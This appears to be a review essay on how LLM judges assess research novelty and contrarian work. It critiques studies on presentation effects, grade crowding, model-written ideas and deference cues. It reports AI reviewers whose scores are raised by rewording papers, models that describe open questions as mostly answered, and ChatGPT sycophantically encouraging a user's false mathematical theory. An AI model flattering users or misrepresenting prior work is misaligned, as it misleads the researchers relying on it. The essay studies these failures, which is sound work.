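Presentation still affects AI review scores when the content is controlled more tightly. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) kept every table, figure and numerical result fixed and raised the scores of three AI reviewers by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 through presentation alone. They were searching for wording that scored well, so the increase shows how far scores can move, not how much an ordinary edit would move them. It also reflects many kinds of edit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of novelty claims. Isolating that effect would require repeating the rhetoric experiment with the tables fixed and people checking every pair of rewrites.

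### Novelty phrases in published articles

All 120 papers in the rhetoric experiment came from one machine-learning conference, and language models wrote the variants. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined authors' own wording in 99,245 journal articles from almost every academic field. Universities had submitted the articles to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models had scored the articles from their titles and abstracts on the REF's scale, which runs from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading).

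To find novelty claims, Kousha and Thelwall extracted all 30,303 common three-word sequences from the abstracts. A small language model picked out 810 that might signal a novelty claim. The two researchers judged these independently and kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of these phrases.

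Those abstracts had higher overall scores in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. The difference ranged from 0.08 points in health and life sciences to 0.11 in social sciences. It was largest for originality, one of the REF's three quality criteria. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of the 34 narrower subject areas, and the four exceptions were arts and humanities subjects with few such abstracts.

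This correlation may arise because researchers who have done something new are more likely to say so. A judge that recognised original work perfectly and ignored claims of novelty would still give higher originality scores to abstracts with these phrases. The near-zero gap on rigour in the health and life sciences fits this explanation quite well, since new work need not be more rigorous. In the rhetoric experiment, by contrast, soundness scores also changed.

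Abstract length could also produce some of the gap. A longer abstract is more likely to contain one of the 282 phrases, and ChatGPT tends to give longer abstracts higher scores anyway. No one checked each phrase in context, so some may describe other people's work.

Comparing individual phrases doesn't settle whether the wording of abstracts or their content drives the scores. Abstracts with "report the first" scored 0.35 points higher for originality than abstracts with other novelty phrases, while those with "for the first" scored only 0.09 higher. Both phrases claim priority, so if the claim alone drove the scores, the gaps should be similar. The difference suggests that subject or content also affects the scores. Abstracts that combined several kinds of claim, such as being first and using a novel method, scored highest. That could be because of the added claims or because the papers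 were new in more ways.

If ChatGPT rated articles with novelty phrases higher than experts who had read the same articles did, real originality would be a less likely explanation. The REF had expert scores but deleted them for privacy reasons, leaving only the average for each department. Kousha and Thelwall used that average as a stand-in for the expert score of every article from the department. They compared each article's percentile rank under ChatGPT with its rank under the stand-in. Articles with novelty phrases ranked relatively higher under ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 subject areas, and the difference was statistically significant in 26.

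An invented example shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose experts gave a department's four articles 4, 3, 3 and 2 stars, an average of 3. The four-star article is highly original and has a novelty claim in its abstract. ChatGPT also gives it 4, but the article's stand-in score is the department's average of 3, so ChatGPT looks too generous. Articles that are better than their department's average will show this pattern even if ChatGPT makes no mistakes. If novelty phrases are more common in such articles, ChatGPT will appear to favour those phrases unduly. Kousha and Thelwall themselves say that departmental averages cannot show whether ChatGPT is more sensitive to novelty wording than expert reviewers are.

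Their study still shows that the association extends far beyond machine learning. On its own, it gives little reason to think that adding "for the first time" to an abstract would raise its score. The evidence for a causal effect comes from the rewriting experiments.

### A wider sensitivity to presentation

In the rhetoric experiment, playing up favourable comparisons raised scores about as much as claiming novelty did, and signposting the contributions also helped.

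Ji and colleagues tested a broader set of styles on 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers, making 15 versions of each idea. Some versions changed only the style, by adding novelty claims, grand visions, certainty or wordiness. Others changed the substance, by removing the support for an idea or introducing a flaw in its logic. Six models scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

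Their main measure, the style bias index, compares a restyled idea with a neutral paraphrase of the same idea. After a shared term cancels, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|J(\text{restyled})-J(\text{paraphrased})\big|,$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566. The index shows that scores moved, but the absolute value hides the direction. A judge that gives boastful ideas half a point more and a judge that gives them half a point less have the same index. Random variation between runs also raises it, because differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. And it pools novelty claims with the other styles. So it can't show that novelty claims help, and the two criteria that moved most were clarity and feasibility.

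Ji and colleagues tested this more directly by pairing strong ideas in plain language with weak ideas in persuasive language. General-purpose judges scored the strong idea higher in only 55% of pairs. In a separate test of whether they could recognise differences in substance, the same judges picked the stronger idea in only 50% of pairs. Both tests count ties as failures, so a judge that gives every idea the same mark scores zero. The judges seem mainly to have struggled to tell good ideas from bad ones, with or without persuasive language. Results also varied widely between judges. Without background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong, plainly worded idea higher in 94% of pairs, while the older Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%.

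Restyling ideas can still affect which ones are selected. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. For a system that funds or pursues only its highest-ranked ideas, those changes could matter more than a small shift in the average score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised AI ratings of papers by changing only the abstract. New abstracts that stayed faithful to the paper raised ratings more often than ones that overclaimed. This suggests that AI reviewers don't particularly favor grand claims, though it is the only study that compared exaggeration with other rewording.

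The rewriting experiments therefore show that AI reviewers respond to how strongly a paper claims novelty, as part of a broader sensitivity to presentation. The response to novelty claims is a form of novelty bias. It is not contrarianism bias, because the assertive and cautious versions of a paper report the same finding. Nor is it a preference for false claims, since the rewriters were told to press only claims that the paper supported. A replication that "firmly establishes" a familiar effect might gain as much from its wording as a paper that overturns the effect.

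## How AI judges grade the novelty of an idea

Many systems ask a model directly how new an idea is. Studies from 2026 find errors in the answers, but seem to differ on the direction of those errors. In some studies, models give nearly every idea a middling grade. In others, they overrate ideas written by models or describe unstudied questions as partly answered. None of the studies tested for contrarianism bias.

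### What the judge sees and what it returns

The judge usually receives a short description of an idea and a list of related papers, mostly as titles and abstracts. It compares the idea with the papers and returns a grade with a written reason. Checking that grade requires ideas that experts have already graded. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) presents a set of these called RINoBench.

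They started with 6,410 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had rated "novelty and significance" on two scales, one technical and one empirical. They dropped every paper on which those ratings differed by more than one point, averaged the ratings for each remaining paper and sorted the averages into five grades. A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. After quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with about 25 related papers from the submission's own references.

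| Grade | Meaning in the rubric | Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not novel: every aspect already exists | 75 |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work | 299 |
| 3 | Somewhat novel: a new combination, a new context or an incremental update | 436 |
| 4 | Novel: introduces aspects that existing work lacks | 403 |
| 5 | Highly novel, and may open new research directions | 168 |

The reviewers rated novelty together with significance, while the models' rubric is almost entirely about what already exists. A reviewer could therefore give a previously unpublished idea a low rating because it seemed unimportant, but a model following the rubric would have little reason to do so.

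### Grades crowd into the middle

Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. The models mostly gave grades of 3 and 4. None correctly identified a grade-1 idea, and five never correctly gave a 5. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same "medium novelty" bias in six mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They report one partial exception, Gemini 3 Pro, but this may be an error in their table. The model's five scores do not average to its stated overall score, but they would if the row were moved one column to the right with a zero at each end.

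Both studies measure accuracy with the F1 score. For each grade, let $P$ be the share of ideas given that grade that deserved it, and $R$ the share of ideas deserving the grade that received it. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and the macro-F1 is the average over the five grades, usually multiplied by 100. The best model in the first study, GPT-5, scored 17.2. The best in the second, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 17.1.

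Those scores look very low, and picking grades at random would get about 18.5 on this test set. Macro-F1 counts every grade equally, so a judge that never gives a 1 or a 5 scores zero on two of the five grades. The scores therefore mostly reflect the crowding of grades, and are little evidence of whether the judge can tell a more novel idea from a less novel one.

Schopf and Färber also report that the models' grades differed from the reviewers' by about one point on average. They find this somewhat reassuring, but I don't think it is, because a judge that answered 3 every time would be off by 0.86 points on average, which is better than GPT-5's 0.93. A judge that answered 4 every time would score almost exactly the same as Llama 3.3 70B.

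*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides a better test of whether models can tell more novel ideas from less novel ones. It compares ideas that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 with ideas they had graded 1 or 2, and measures how often a model gives the higher grade to the idea from the first group, counting ties as half. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 68%, where chance is 50%, but they never gave a 5 on the test set. So the models can partly tell which work is more novel, but they use too little of the scale.

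The reviewers' average grade was 3.2, so a judge whose grades stay between 3 and 4 overrates derivative ideas and underrates the most original ones, rather than favoring novelty in general. Anyone using its grades to screen ideas would keep too many stale ones and have trouble finding the exceptional ones.

### Good reasons, wrong grades

The models' written reasons look much better than their grades. In Schopf and Färber's test, the reasons covered 86–90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75–86% of their points about what was new. Few of the models' points lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

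These percentages probably overstate how well the models did. The score is the number of a model's points that the human reasons support, divided by the number of human points and capped at 100%. A model that makes the same valid point three times gets credit for it three times, and the models tended to write more points than the reviewers did. Schopf and Färber had also removed ideas whose human reasons did not rest on the idea or the listed papers. This excluded cases in which a reviewer relied on knowledge from outside the list, which are probably the hardest.

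Schopf and colleagues conclude that models often contain more information about an idea's novelty than their grades reflect, because predicting the reviewers' grades from a model's internal activity works better than asking the model for a grade. The improvement is modest, with macro-F1 scores between 20.0 and 25.2, so the internal information can't be very precise either. The section on what reduces the bias covers this method and the other remedies.

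Zyskind suggests a simpler explanation, that the rubric leads judges to give middling grades. Grade 3 covers incremental updates and new combinations of known methods, which describes many machine-learning papers, including ones reviewers find tedious. Two of the current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave a 3 in 48 of 60 ratings of ideas that reviewers had graded 1 or 2.

Missing references don't explain much of the crowding. Zyskind tested whether the models were too generous because authors had left the most damaging paper out of their references. He took another 20 ICLR submissions that reviewers had rated low for novelty and, for each, added a closely related paper that a reviewer had cited and the authors had omitted. Only three of the two models' 40 ratings changed, each from 3 to 2.

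The RINoBench ideas are several years old, so current models may have been trained on the resulting papers and may call an idea old because they remember the very paper it led to. When Zyskind asked models which work answered each idea's question, their replies suggested that they recognised 72% of the grade-5 ideas and 33% of the grade-1 ideas. In ordinary conversation, current models described 58% of the grade-5 ideas as already studied, against 28% of the grade-1 ideas. Their novelty grades separated high-rated from low-rated ideas about equally well with and without signs of recognition, so memory seems to distort the conversational answers more than the ranking.

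### Questions from models against questions from papers

The ideas in RINoBench all came from people. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions written by models with questions taken from real papers. Its test set, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers.

Few papers state their research question outright, so language models reconstructed each paper's question. They identified the earlier work that had most influenced the paper, worked out which gaps in that work the paper addressed, and wrote a question connecting those gaps to the paper's contributions. People checked 50 of the reconstructed questions against the papers and approved all of them. Six models then received the same earlier work, and each wrote five questions of its own.

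Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for non-obviousness. A question gets 0 for non-obviousness if it is the next experiment any reader would propose, and 3 if it takes an angle that the background papers don't hint at. The judges scored questions one at a time and also side by side. In both cases, the result depends on

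$$d=\max(s_1,\dots,s_5)-s_{\text{authors}},$$

where $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the scores of a model's five questions. The model wins if $d$ is above zero.

For 50 cases, two human experts also compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. These are the verdicts on non-obviousness:

| Who judged | GPT-5.5 wins | Authors win | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
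| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues call this a "novelty mirage". The experts and the judges clearly lean in opposite directions, but the scoring exaggerates the gap.

If a judge had no preference and drew all six scores at random from the same range, the authors' question would come top one time in six. One of GPT-5.5's five questions would come top in the other 83% of cases, assuming no ties, which is almost exactly the model's share with Gemini as the judge. DeepSeek put the authors' question alone at the top in 18% of cases, slightly more often than one in six. Selecting the best of five could therefore account for most of the judges' apparent preference for GPT-5.5's questions.

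How strongly the judges prefer model-written questions also depends on which model wrote them. In the side-by-side scoring on the full set, Gemini rated the authors' question above all five from the smaller model Qwen3-30B in about 40% of cases, but above all five from GPT-5.5 in only about 8%.

Selection can't explain the experts' verdicts, because each expert compared one question with one other. If the judges' scores tracked real novelty even a little, picking the best of five should have helped GPT-5.5 with the experts too. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one of them. The second expert chose the authors' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

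The two experts also agreed with each other on only 60% of cases. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, given how strongly each leaned towards the authors. They shared a general preference but often disagreed about which questions deserved it, so their case-by-case judgments are an unreliable standard to measure anyone against.

Self-preference in the narrow sense, a model favouring its own writing, does not explain the result. OpenAI built GPT-5.5, while the judges came from Google and DeepSeek. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the final wording of the authors' questions, so a preference for its own prose should have favoured those questions. The models may still have similar preferences because their developers trained them on similar text.

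The experts' comments suggest another explanation. They found many of the generated questions narrow, more like small adjustments to one background paper than new directions. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges how closely each question depended on one source paper, the judges agreed with the experts, rating the authors' question less dependent in 82% and 90% of the same 50 cases.

The judges could therefore recognise narrow questions, but they didn't count narrowness against novelty. When Sinhahajari and colleagues changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, Gemini's own average score for their originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90. A narrow question, such as whether one component of last year's method still helps on some other dataset, is new if nobody has asked it, and a judge that takes newness literally will reward it. Experts seem to want a new question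 to matter as well. In a second round of 50 cases with the broader questions, both experts again preferred the authors' questions to Gemini's, in 62% and 56% of cases.

### Novelty verdicts in full reviews

An AI reviewer can also call a paper novel in the text of a review. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems' reviews of 600 papers from recent machine-learning conferences with the human reviews. A language model extracted each review's statements about novelty and labelled the position they expressed.

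One system, SEA, called the contribution novel in 83% of its statements, compared with 62% for the human reviewers. DeepReview did so in 41%, called the contribution not novel in 21%, and was unclear in most of the rest. DeepReview was the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, which may partly explain why it called work novel less often, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

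These percentages are rough, because when researchers audited the extracted statements, only 42% were proper judgments of novelty. The errors could affect some systems more than others, so I trust the large difference between SEA and DeepReview more than the exact gap between either system and the human reviewers.

SEA also received the highest score for how well the literature supported its statements. Phan and colleagues checked each statement by searching for earlier papers. A claim that work is novel looks well supported if the search finds nothing similar, but a claim that it is not novel is supported only if the search finds the particular paper that did the work first. The search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, so the scoring favours a reviewer that calls work novel. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and don't treat the score as proof that a paper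 is novel.

### Open questions that sound already answered

In Zyskind's main experiment, models made new research sound older than it is. He drew 40 research questions from papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he limited the models' literature searches to work from before the submission deadline, so the questions were still open based on the information available to the models.

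Each model answered in two separate sessions, using the same retrieved papers. In one, it had to answer yes or no: has anyone studied this? In the other, it responded as it would to a researcher checking the literature before starting a project. Two other models read these ordinary answers and labelled each one as presenting the question as studied, as plainly open, or as something in between. The reporting gap is

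$$\Delta = 100\,\big[\Pr(\text{answers "no"})-\Pr(\text{plainly says it is open})\big].$$

| Model | Answered that nobody had studied it | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |

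A model that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score in the first column. Zyskind therefore also tested questions that published papers had already answered, mixed with altered versions that his searches suggested nobody had studied. The six models judged 89–99% of these questions correctly, with both kinds weighted equally, so they weren't answering "no" to everything. They were also much more explicit when a question was old than when it was new. When they were given the paper that answered a question, 88–100% of their ordinary answers said that someone had studied it.

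The ordinary answers rarely claimed that somebody had fully studied an open question. They usually acknowledged that it was open but said earlier papers had covered most of it. One of the 40 questions was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used far more of each user's history.

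Some hedging is useful because a researcher should hear about close earlier work, but much of what the models reported about that work was wrong. In 43 cases, they described a cited paper as answering the question or as differing in just one important part. GPT-6 Astra independently checked these descriptions and rejected 34 of them. The models themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when asked to check the papers separately.

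More capable models judged novelty more accurately but also hedged more. Zyskind gave 22 models identical questions and papers and compared the results with a public index of general capability. The index correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of their yes-or-no judgments and at 0.81 with the reporting gap. The second correlation is partly built in, because a weak model that wrongly judges an open question to be already studied has no correct judgment to leave unreported. But on the questions from accepted papers, stronger models also less often said plainly that a question was open, with a correlation of −0.75.

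Nobody has measured how these answers affect real researchers. Zyskind had other models read the answers and give advice. When an answer failed to say the question was open, the models recommended pursuing the project but explaining what it added 84% of the time, compared with 23% after a plain answer. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. The likely harm is that new work will look less new, not that people will abandon it.

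### What the judge was asked, and whose ideas it judged

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the models are asked about novelty. A novelty grade seems to depend mainly on how close the idea is to the papers in the prompt. Zyskind took 40 questions that had already been studied and 40 altered versions that were open, and gave the models related papers but never the one with the answer. When a studied question was compared with an open one, the models' estimates of whether anyone had studied each question put the two in the right order 84% of the time. Their novelty grades did so 52% of the time, which is about chance.

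When he put the answering paper on the list, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave grades averaging about 1. So models can call an idea "not novel" when the list contains the same study. But few of the low-rated ideas in RINoBench are likely to be exact repeats. Reviewers seem to have found them stale or unimportant, which is a matter of taste that the rubric barely explains.

A yes-or-no question is about a fact, and a model can answer it using everything it remembers. In open-ended advice, the model has to decide what to emphasise, and closely related papers then dominate the answer. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers about open questions fell from 61% to 33%, though the models judged nearly all of the questions open with either paper.

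Comparing ideas side by side makes it harder for a judge to give them all the same middling score. When the judges in RQ-Bench scored questions one at a time, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases, and 59% were ties. When they compared the questions side by side, the share of wins rose to 49% and ties fell to 37%. A slight preference that produces ties on a coarse scale can decide many direct comparisons.

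For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated weak hypotheses harshly, while LLM judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. The LLM scores crowd together as they do in RINoBench, although these hypotheses come from fields far from machine learning.

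The judges in this study also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so these scores can't be compared with human ratings. But they aren't inflated by best-of-five selection, so they are better evidence than RQ-Bench that judges see more novelty in ideas that models wrote. A similar pattern appears in fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM judge gave every AI-written story full marks for originality, while people saw little difference in quality between those stories and human ones.

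One possible reason is that authors write the background of a paper to lead up to their own question, which makes the question look like a natural next step. In RQ-Bench, the authors' questions were closer in meaning to the background papers than the models' questions were. A judge that treats distance from the supplied text as novelty would score the authors' questions lower because the background motivates them well.

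In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) varied both the form of the question and the source of the ideas. They paired ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised for originality with less novel ideas on similar topics. Each less novel idea was either a rejected paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced from little more than the name of the field. Judges were generally worse at picking the more novel idea when the other one came from a model.

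Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the human ones. To check this, they asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs, each with one human and one generated idea. The strongest judge had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of these pairs, but the professor preferred it in all 30. This is one person's opinion, but the test was blind and used the pairs most likely to prove the assumption wrong.

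A line in the prompt warning judges not to credit trivial combinations made little difference on pairs of human ideas. Removing it hurt every judge once generated ideas were involved, which suggests that models often produce ideas by joining familiar parts and that judges take the join for a discovery. (Whether such ideas hold up when someone carries them out is a matter for the section on AI-scientist systems.)

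Small changes in wording can outweigh all of these patterns. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Removing the sentence about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 points. Sternlicht and colleagues also had judges compare the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model, as developers do when they want to show that a new system is more creative. Changing only the prompt shifted the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 points.

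## Unusual and counterintuitive work: favoured or held back?

An LLM judge can recognise that a conclusion is new and still mark it down for contradicting what people in the field believe, or it could reward the contradiction. Researchers have studied how judges respond to novelty far more than how they respond to contradiction, so the evidence on contrarianism bias is mostly indirect. Much of it suggests that judges score unusual work no differently or somewhat lower. The main exception is an experiment with checkable claims, in which the claims a judge favoured were much less often true.

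### Funding decisions on novel proposals

The most direct evidence that AI judges hold unusual work back comes from research funding. In *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty* (2026), Machado gave ChatGPT-4o pairs of proposals, drawn from 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund, and had it pick which to fund. According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to be chosen for funding by humans, but no more likely to be chosen by ChatGPT.

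This result shows indifference to novelty, not a bias against it. A biased judge would choose novel proposals less often than ordinary ones of equal quality, and finding no link doesn't establish that. With only 139 proposals, the study could also have missed a modest preference in either direction.

The comparison may also make the human funders seem to favour novelty more than they did. Funders who liked a proposal overall may have rated it as more novel (the halo effect), so their novelty ratings could predict funding even if novelty didn't affect their decisions. ChatGPT didn't share their overall impressions, so its choices would track those ratings less closely even if it valued novelty just as much. A fairer test would measure novelty independently of both the funders and ChatGPT, as Boudreau and colleagues did for human evaluators when they found that the most novel proposals received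 lower scores.

How much novelty should count also depends on the funder's instructions. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, studied reviewers' reports for the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields programme. Reviewers stressed novelty in the first stage and scientific quality in the second. A model that applied one standard throughout would differ from the reviewers in at least one stage, even if it had no bias for or against novelty.

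Kousha and Thelwall also describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which six models compared biomedical papers with earlier related ones. One set mixed Nobel Prize papers with other papers by the same laureates and with random papers. The models could partly tell the levels of originality apart, though they were too lenient. But Nobel Prize papers are famous, so a model that ranks them highly today may only be reflecting their reputation, and might have rated them quite differently before their conclusions became textbook knowledge.

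### What AI reviews criticise

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, compared reviews by eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with expert reviews of about 680 papers that ICLR had rejected. They sorted each strength and weakness in the reviews by what it concerned, such as validity, clarity or novelty. The models often praised novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, while the experts made that criticism more often.

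Shin and colleagues describe this as neglect of novelty, but it applies only to the weaknesses. The judge is lenient about novelty with every paper, so an original paper is at a disadvantage only relative to derivative ones, which escape a criticism that human reviewers would have made.

The study's design probably widens the gap. Its expert comments came from meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and justify the decision, and all the papers had been rejected. The experts therefore listed about twice as many weaknesses as strengths, while the models listed roughly equal numbers regardless of the paper.

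Newer models may favour some kinds of originality more than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares the topics of AI and human reviews and finds that several model families praise original problems more than human reviewers do, though this differs between families and doesn't extend to original methods in the same way. Such a preference could help unconventional work, although a paper that asks an unusual question can still reach an expected answer.

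The newest models have a different bias, towards criticisms drawn from the appendix. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review 800 recent conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages, and then to name the sections their criticisms came from. For the 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the criticisms drew on the appendix. In human reviews of papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024, before many reviewers used AI, the share was 8.4%. For GPT-5, an earlier model, it was below 30%.

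The 62.0% includes every criticism with any of its evidence in the appendix. Only 14.2% of the models' criticisms rested on the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% for humans. Many of the others compared the main text with the appendix. One, for example, was that a term had one weight in an equation and another in two appendices. Catching such mismatches can be useful, but Ghosh and colleagues did not check how many of the criticisms were correct. The human reviews were also of older papers, whose appendices were at least 10 pages long.

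Ghosh and colleagues argue that the models' appendix-related criticisms miss the core idea of a paper. Only 1.4% of those criticisms concerned the core idea, but the share for human reviewers was similar, at 1.7%. The larger differences were in presentation, which accounted for 32.2% of the human criticisms and 2.1% of the models', and in methodology, which accounted for 35.7% of the human criticisms and 54.0% of the models'.

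For contrarian work, it matters more that the models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors frame a problem and argue for its importance. Human reviewers often objected to that framing. A paper that opens by claiming that a central assumption is wrong would therefore draw less criticism there from a model. But authors who expect sceptical readers often add extra checks to the appendix, which would give these models more to criticise. Ghosh and colleagues did not study scores, so it isn't clear whether either tendency changes a paper's rating.

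Human reviews have started to look more like the models'. The share of criticisms that drew on the appendix rose from 6.1% in reviews written in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. The timing suggests reviewers are borrowing criticisms from AI, though Ghosh and colleagues note that it doesn't prove this. If so, their objections to a paper's framing could become rarer too.

### Deference to majorities and authorities

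A judge that follows majority opinion may mark contrarian work down. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) define bandwagon bias as a stronger preference for what the majority believes, whether or not it is correct, and authority bias as giving a statement more credibility because of its source, regardless of the evidence. They tested for bandwagon bias by telling judges that 90% of people preferred one of two answers, and for authority bias by adding an invented book citation to an answer.

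Xu and colleagues measured how far such cues move scores. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine test sets and added notes such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" or "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". For authority, they inserted citations in a favourable and an unfavourable version. These are the average changes on a ten-point scale for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores without any cue averaged 5.84:

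| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |

The note about an unhappy majority lowered scores more than any other cue Xu and colleagues tried. The drop ranged from 1.03 points on biomedical questions to 2.46 on common-sense questions. Unfavourable authority cues had their largest effect on biomedical questions, where they lowered scores by 1.25 points.

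Simple conformity can't explain the whole pattern, because praise from the majority also lowered scores. The judge may have treated any note about the majority's opinion as a flaw in the answer. If both notes carried that penalty, the 1.10-point difference between them is the effect of the opinion attributed to the majority.

The effect is probably smaller in stronger models. Across all seven kinds of cue that Xu and colleagues tested, the unfavourable versions lowered scores by 0.85 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.36 with GPT-4.1, both of which are several generations old.

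Deference works against contrarian conclusions because they are ones that most people reject. Authors also have to tell readers that they disagree with the prevailing view. A sentence such as "this contradicts the standard view" could affect a deferential judge in much the same way as the note about unhappy reviewers. If so, authors would lose points for describing the literature honestly.

Extending this result from question answering to research is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment disputed a research finding, and disliking an answer is different from holding another scientific view. Some deference to experts is also reasonable, since the considered opinion of most experts is evidence about whether a claim is true. Deference becomes a bias when a judge gives that opinion too much weight relative to the evidence in the paper, or marks down sound methods because most experts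 doubt the claim.

Deference to authority is less predictable. It favours accepted views when authorities hold them, but it could also lead a judge to favour a fringe theory proposed by a famous scientist. Xu and colleagues' experiment gives little support to that worry, since the favourable citations in it had almost no effect.

A judge may also rely on what it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges that decide whether content is safe, and reported that most kept the large majority of their verdicts when given new information about the context. They changed their verdicts more often when the content used rarer words, which the researchers took as a rough sign that the judge knew less about the subject. If judges of research behave the same way, they would be least likely to accept surprising results on familiar subjects, because their expectations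 are firmest there.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, cites evidence that models may give higher scores to more predictable texts, which would also hold unusual work back. His own results suggest that a model could do this and still favour the language of discovery. Among 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals, the word "novel" appeared in the title or abstract of 12.0% of those that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 6.1% of those it scored below. The difference may come from subject matter, since the model also gave higher scores to laboratory work on genes, cells and viruses than to research with patients, students or questionnaires.

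### Agreeing with a user's grand theory

The popular impression that chatbots favour radical ideas comes largely from conversations. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described how ChatGPT had spent three weeks encouraging Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no advanced training in mathematics, to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical framework. When Brooks described the framework to Google's Gemini in a new conversation, it told him the chance that the discovery was real was extremely low.

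Cases like this look like contrarianism bias because the theories contradict accepted science, but they can also come from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic model would agree just as readily with a user who defended the accepted view.

An experimenter could distinguish contrarianism from sycophancy by showing the judge the same fringe theory twice, once from a user who believes it and once from a user who doubts it. A contrarian judge would favour the theory both times, while a sycophantic judge would agree with each user. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with a conventional theory, because a judge that endorses everything would also favour the fringe theory both times.

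A model may flatter an author who asks for its opinion of "my new theory", and it might do the same for an AI agent that presents an idea as its own. When a conference asks a model to review a stranger's paper, the model has no author to flatter. Reports of chatbots flattering their users are therefore weak evidence of how an AI reviewer would treat a contrarian submission.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

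A judge needs some sense of which results are surprising before it can favour or penalise them, and older models already had this. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Luo and colleagues showed models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts.

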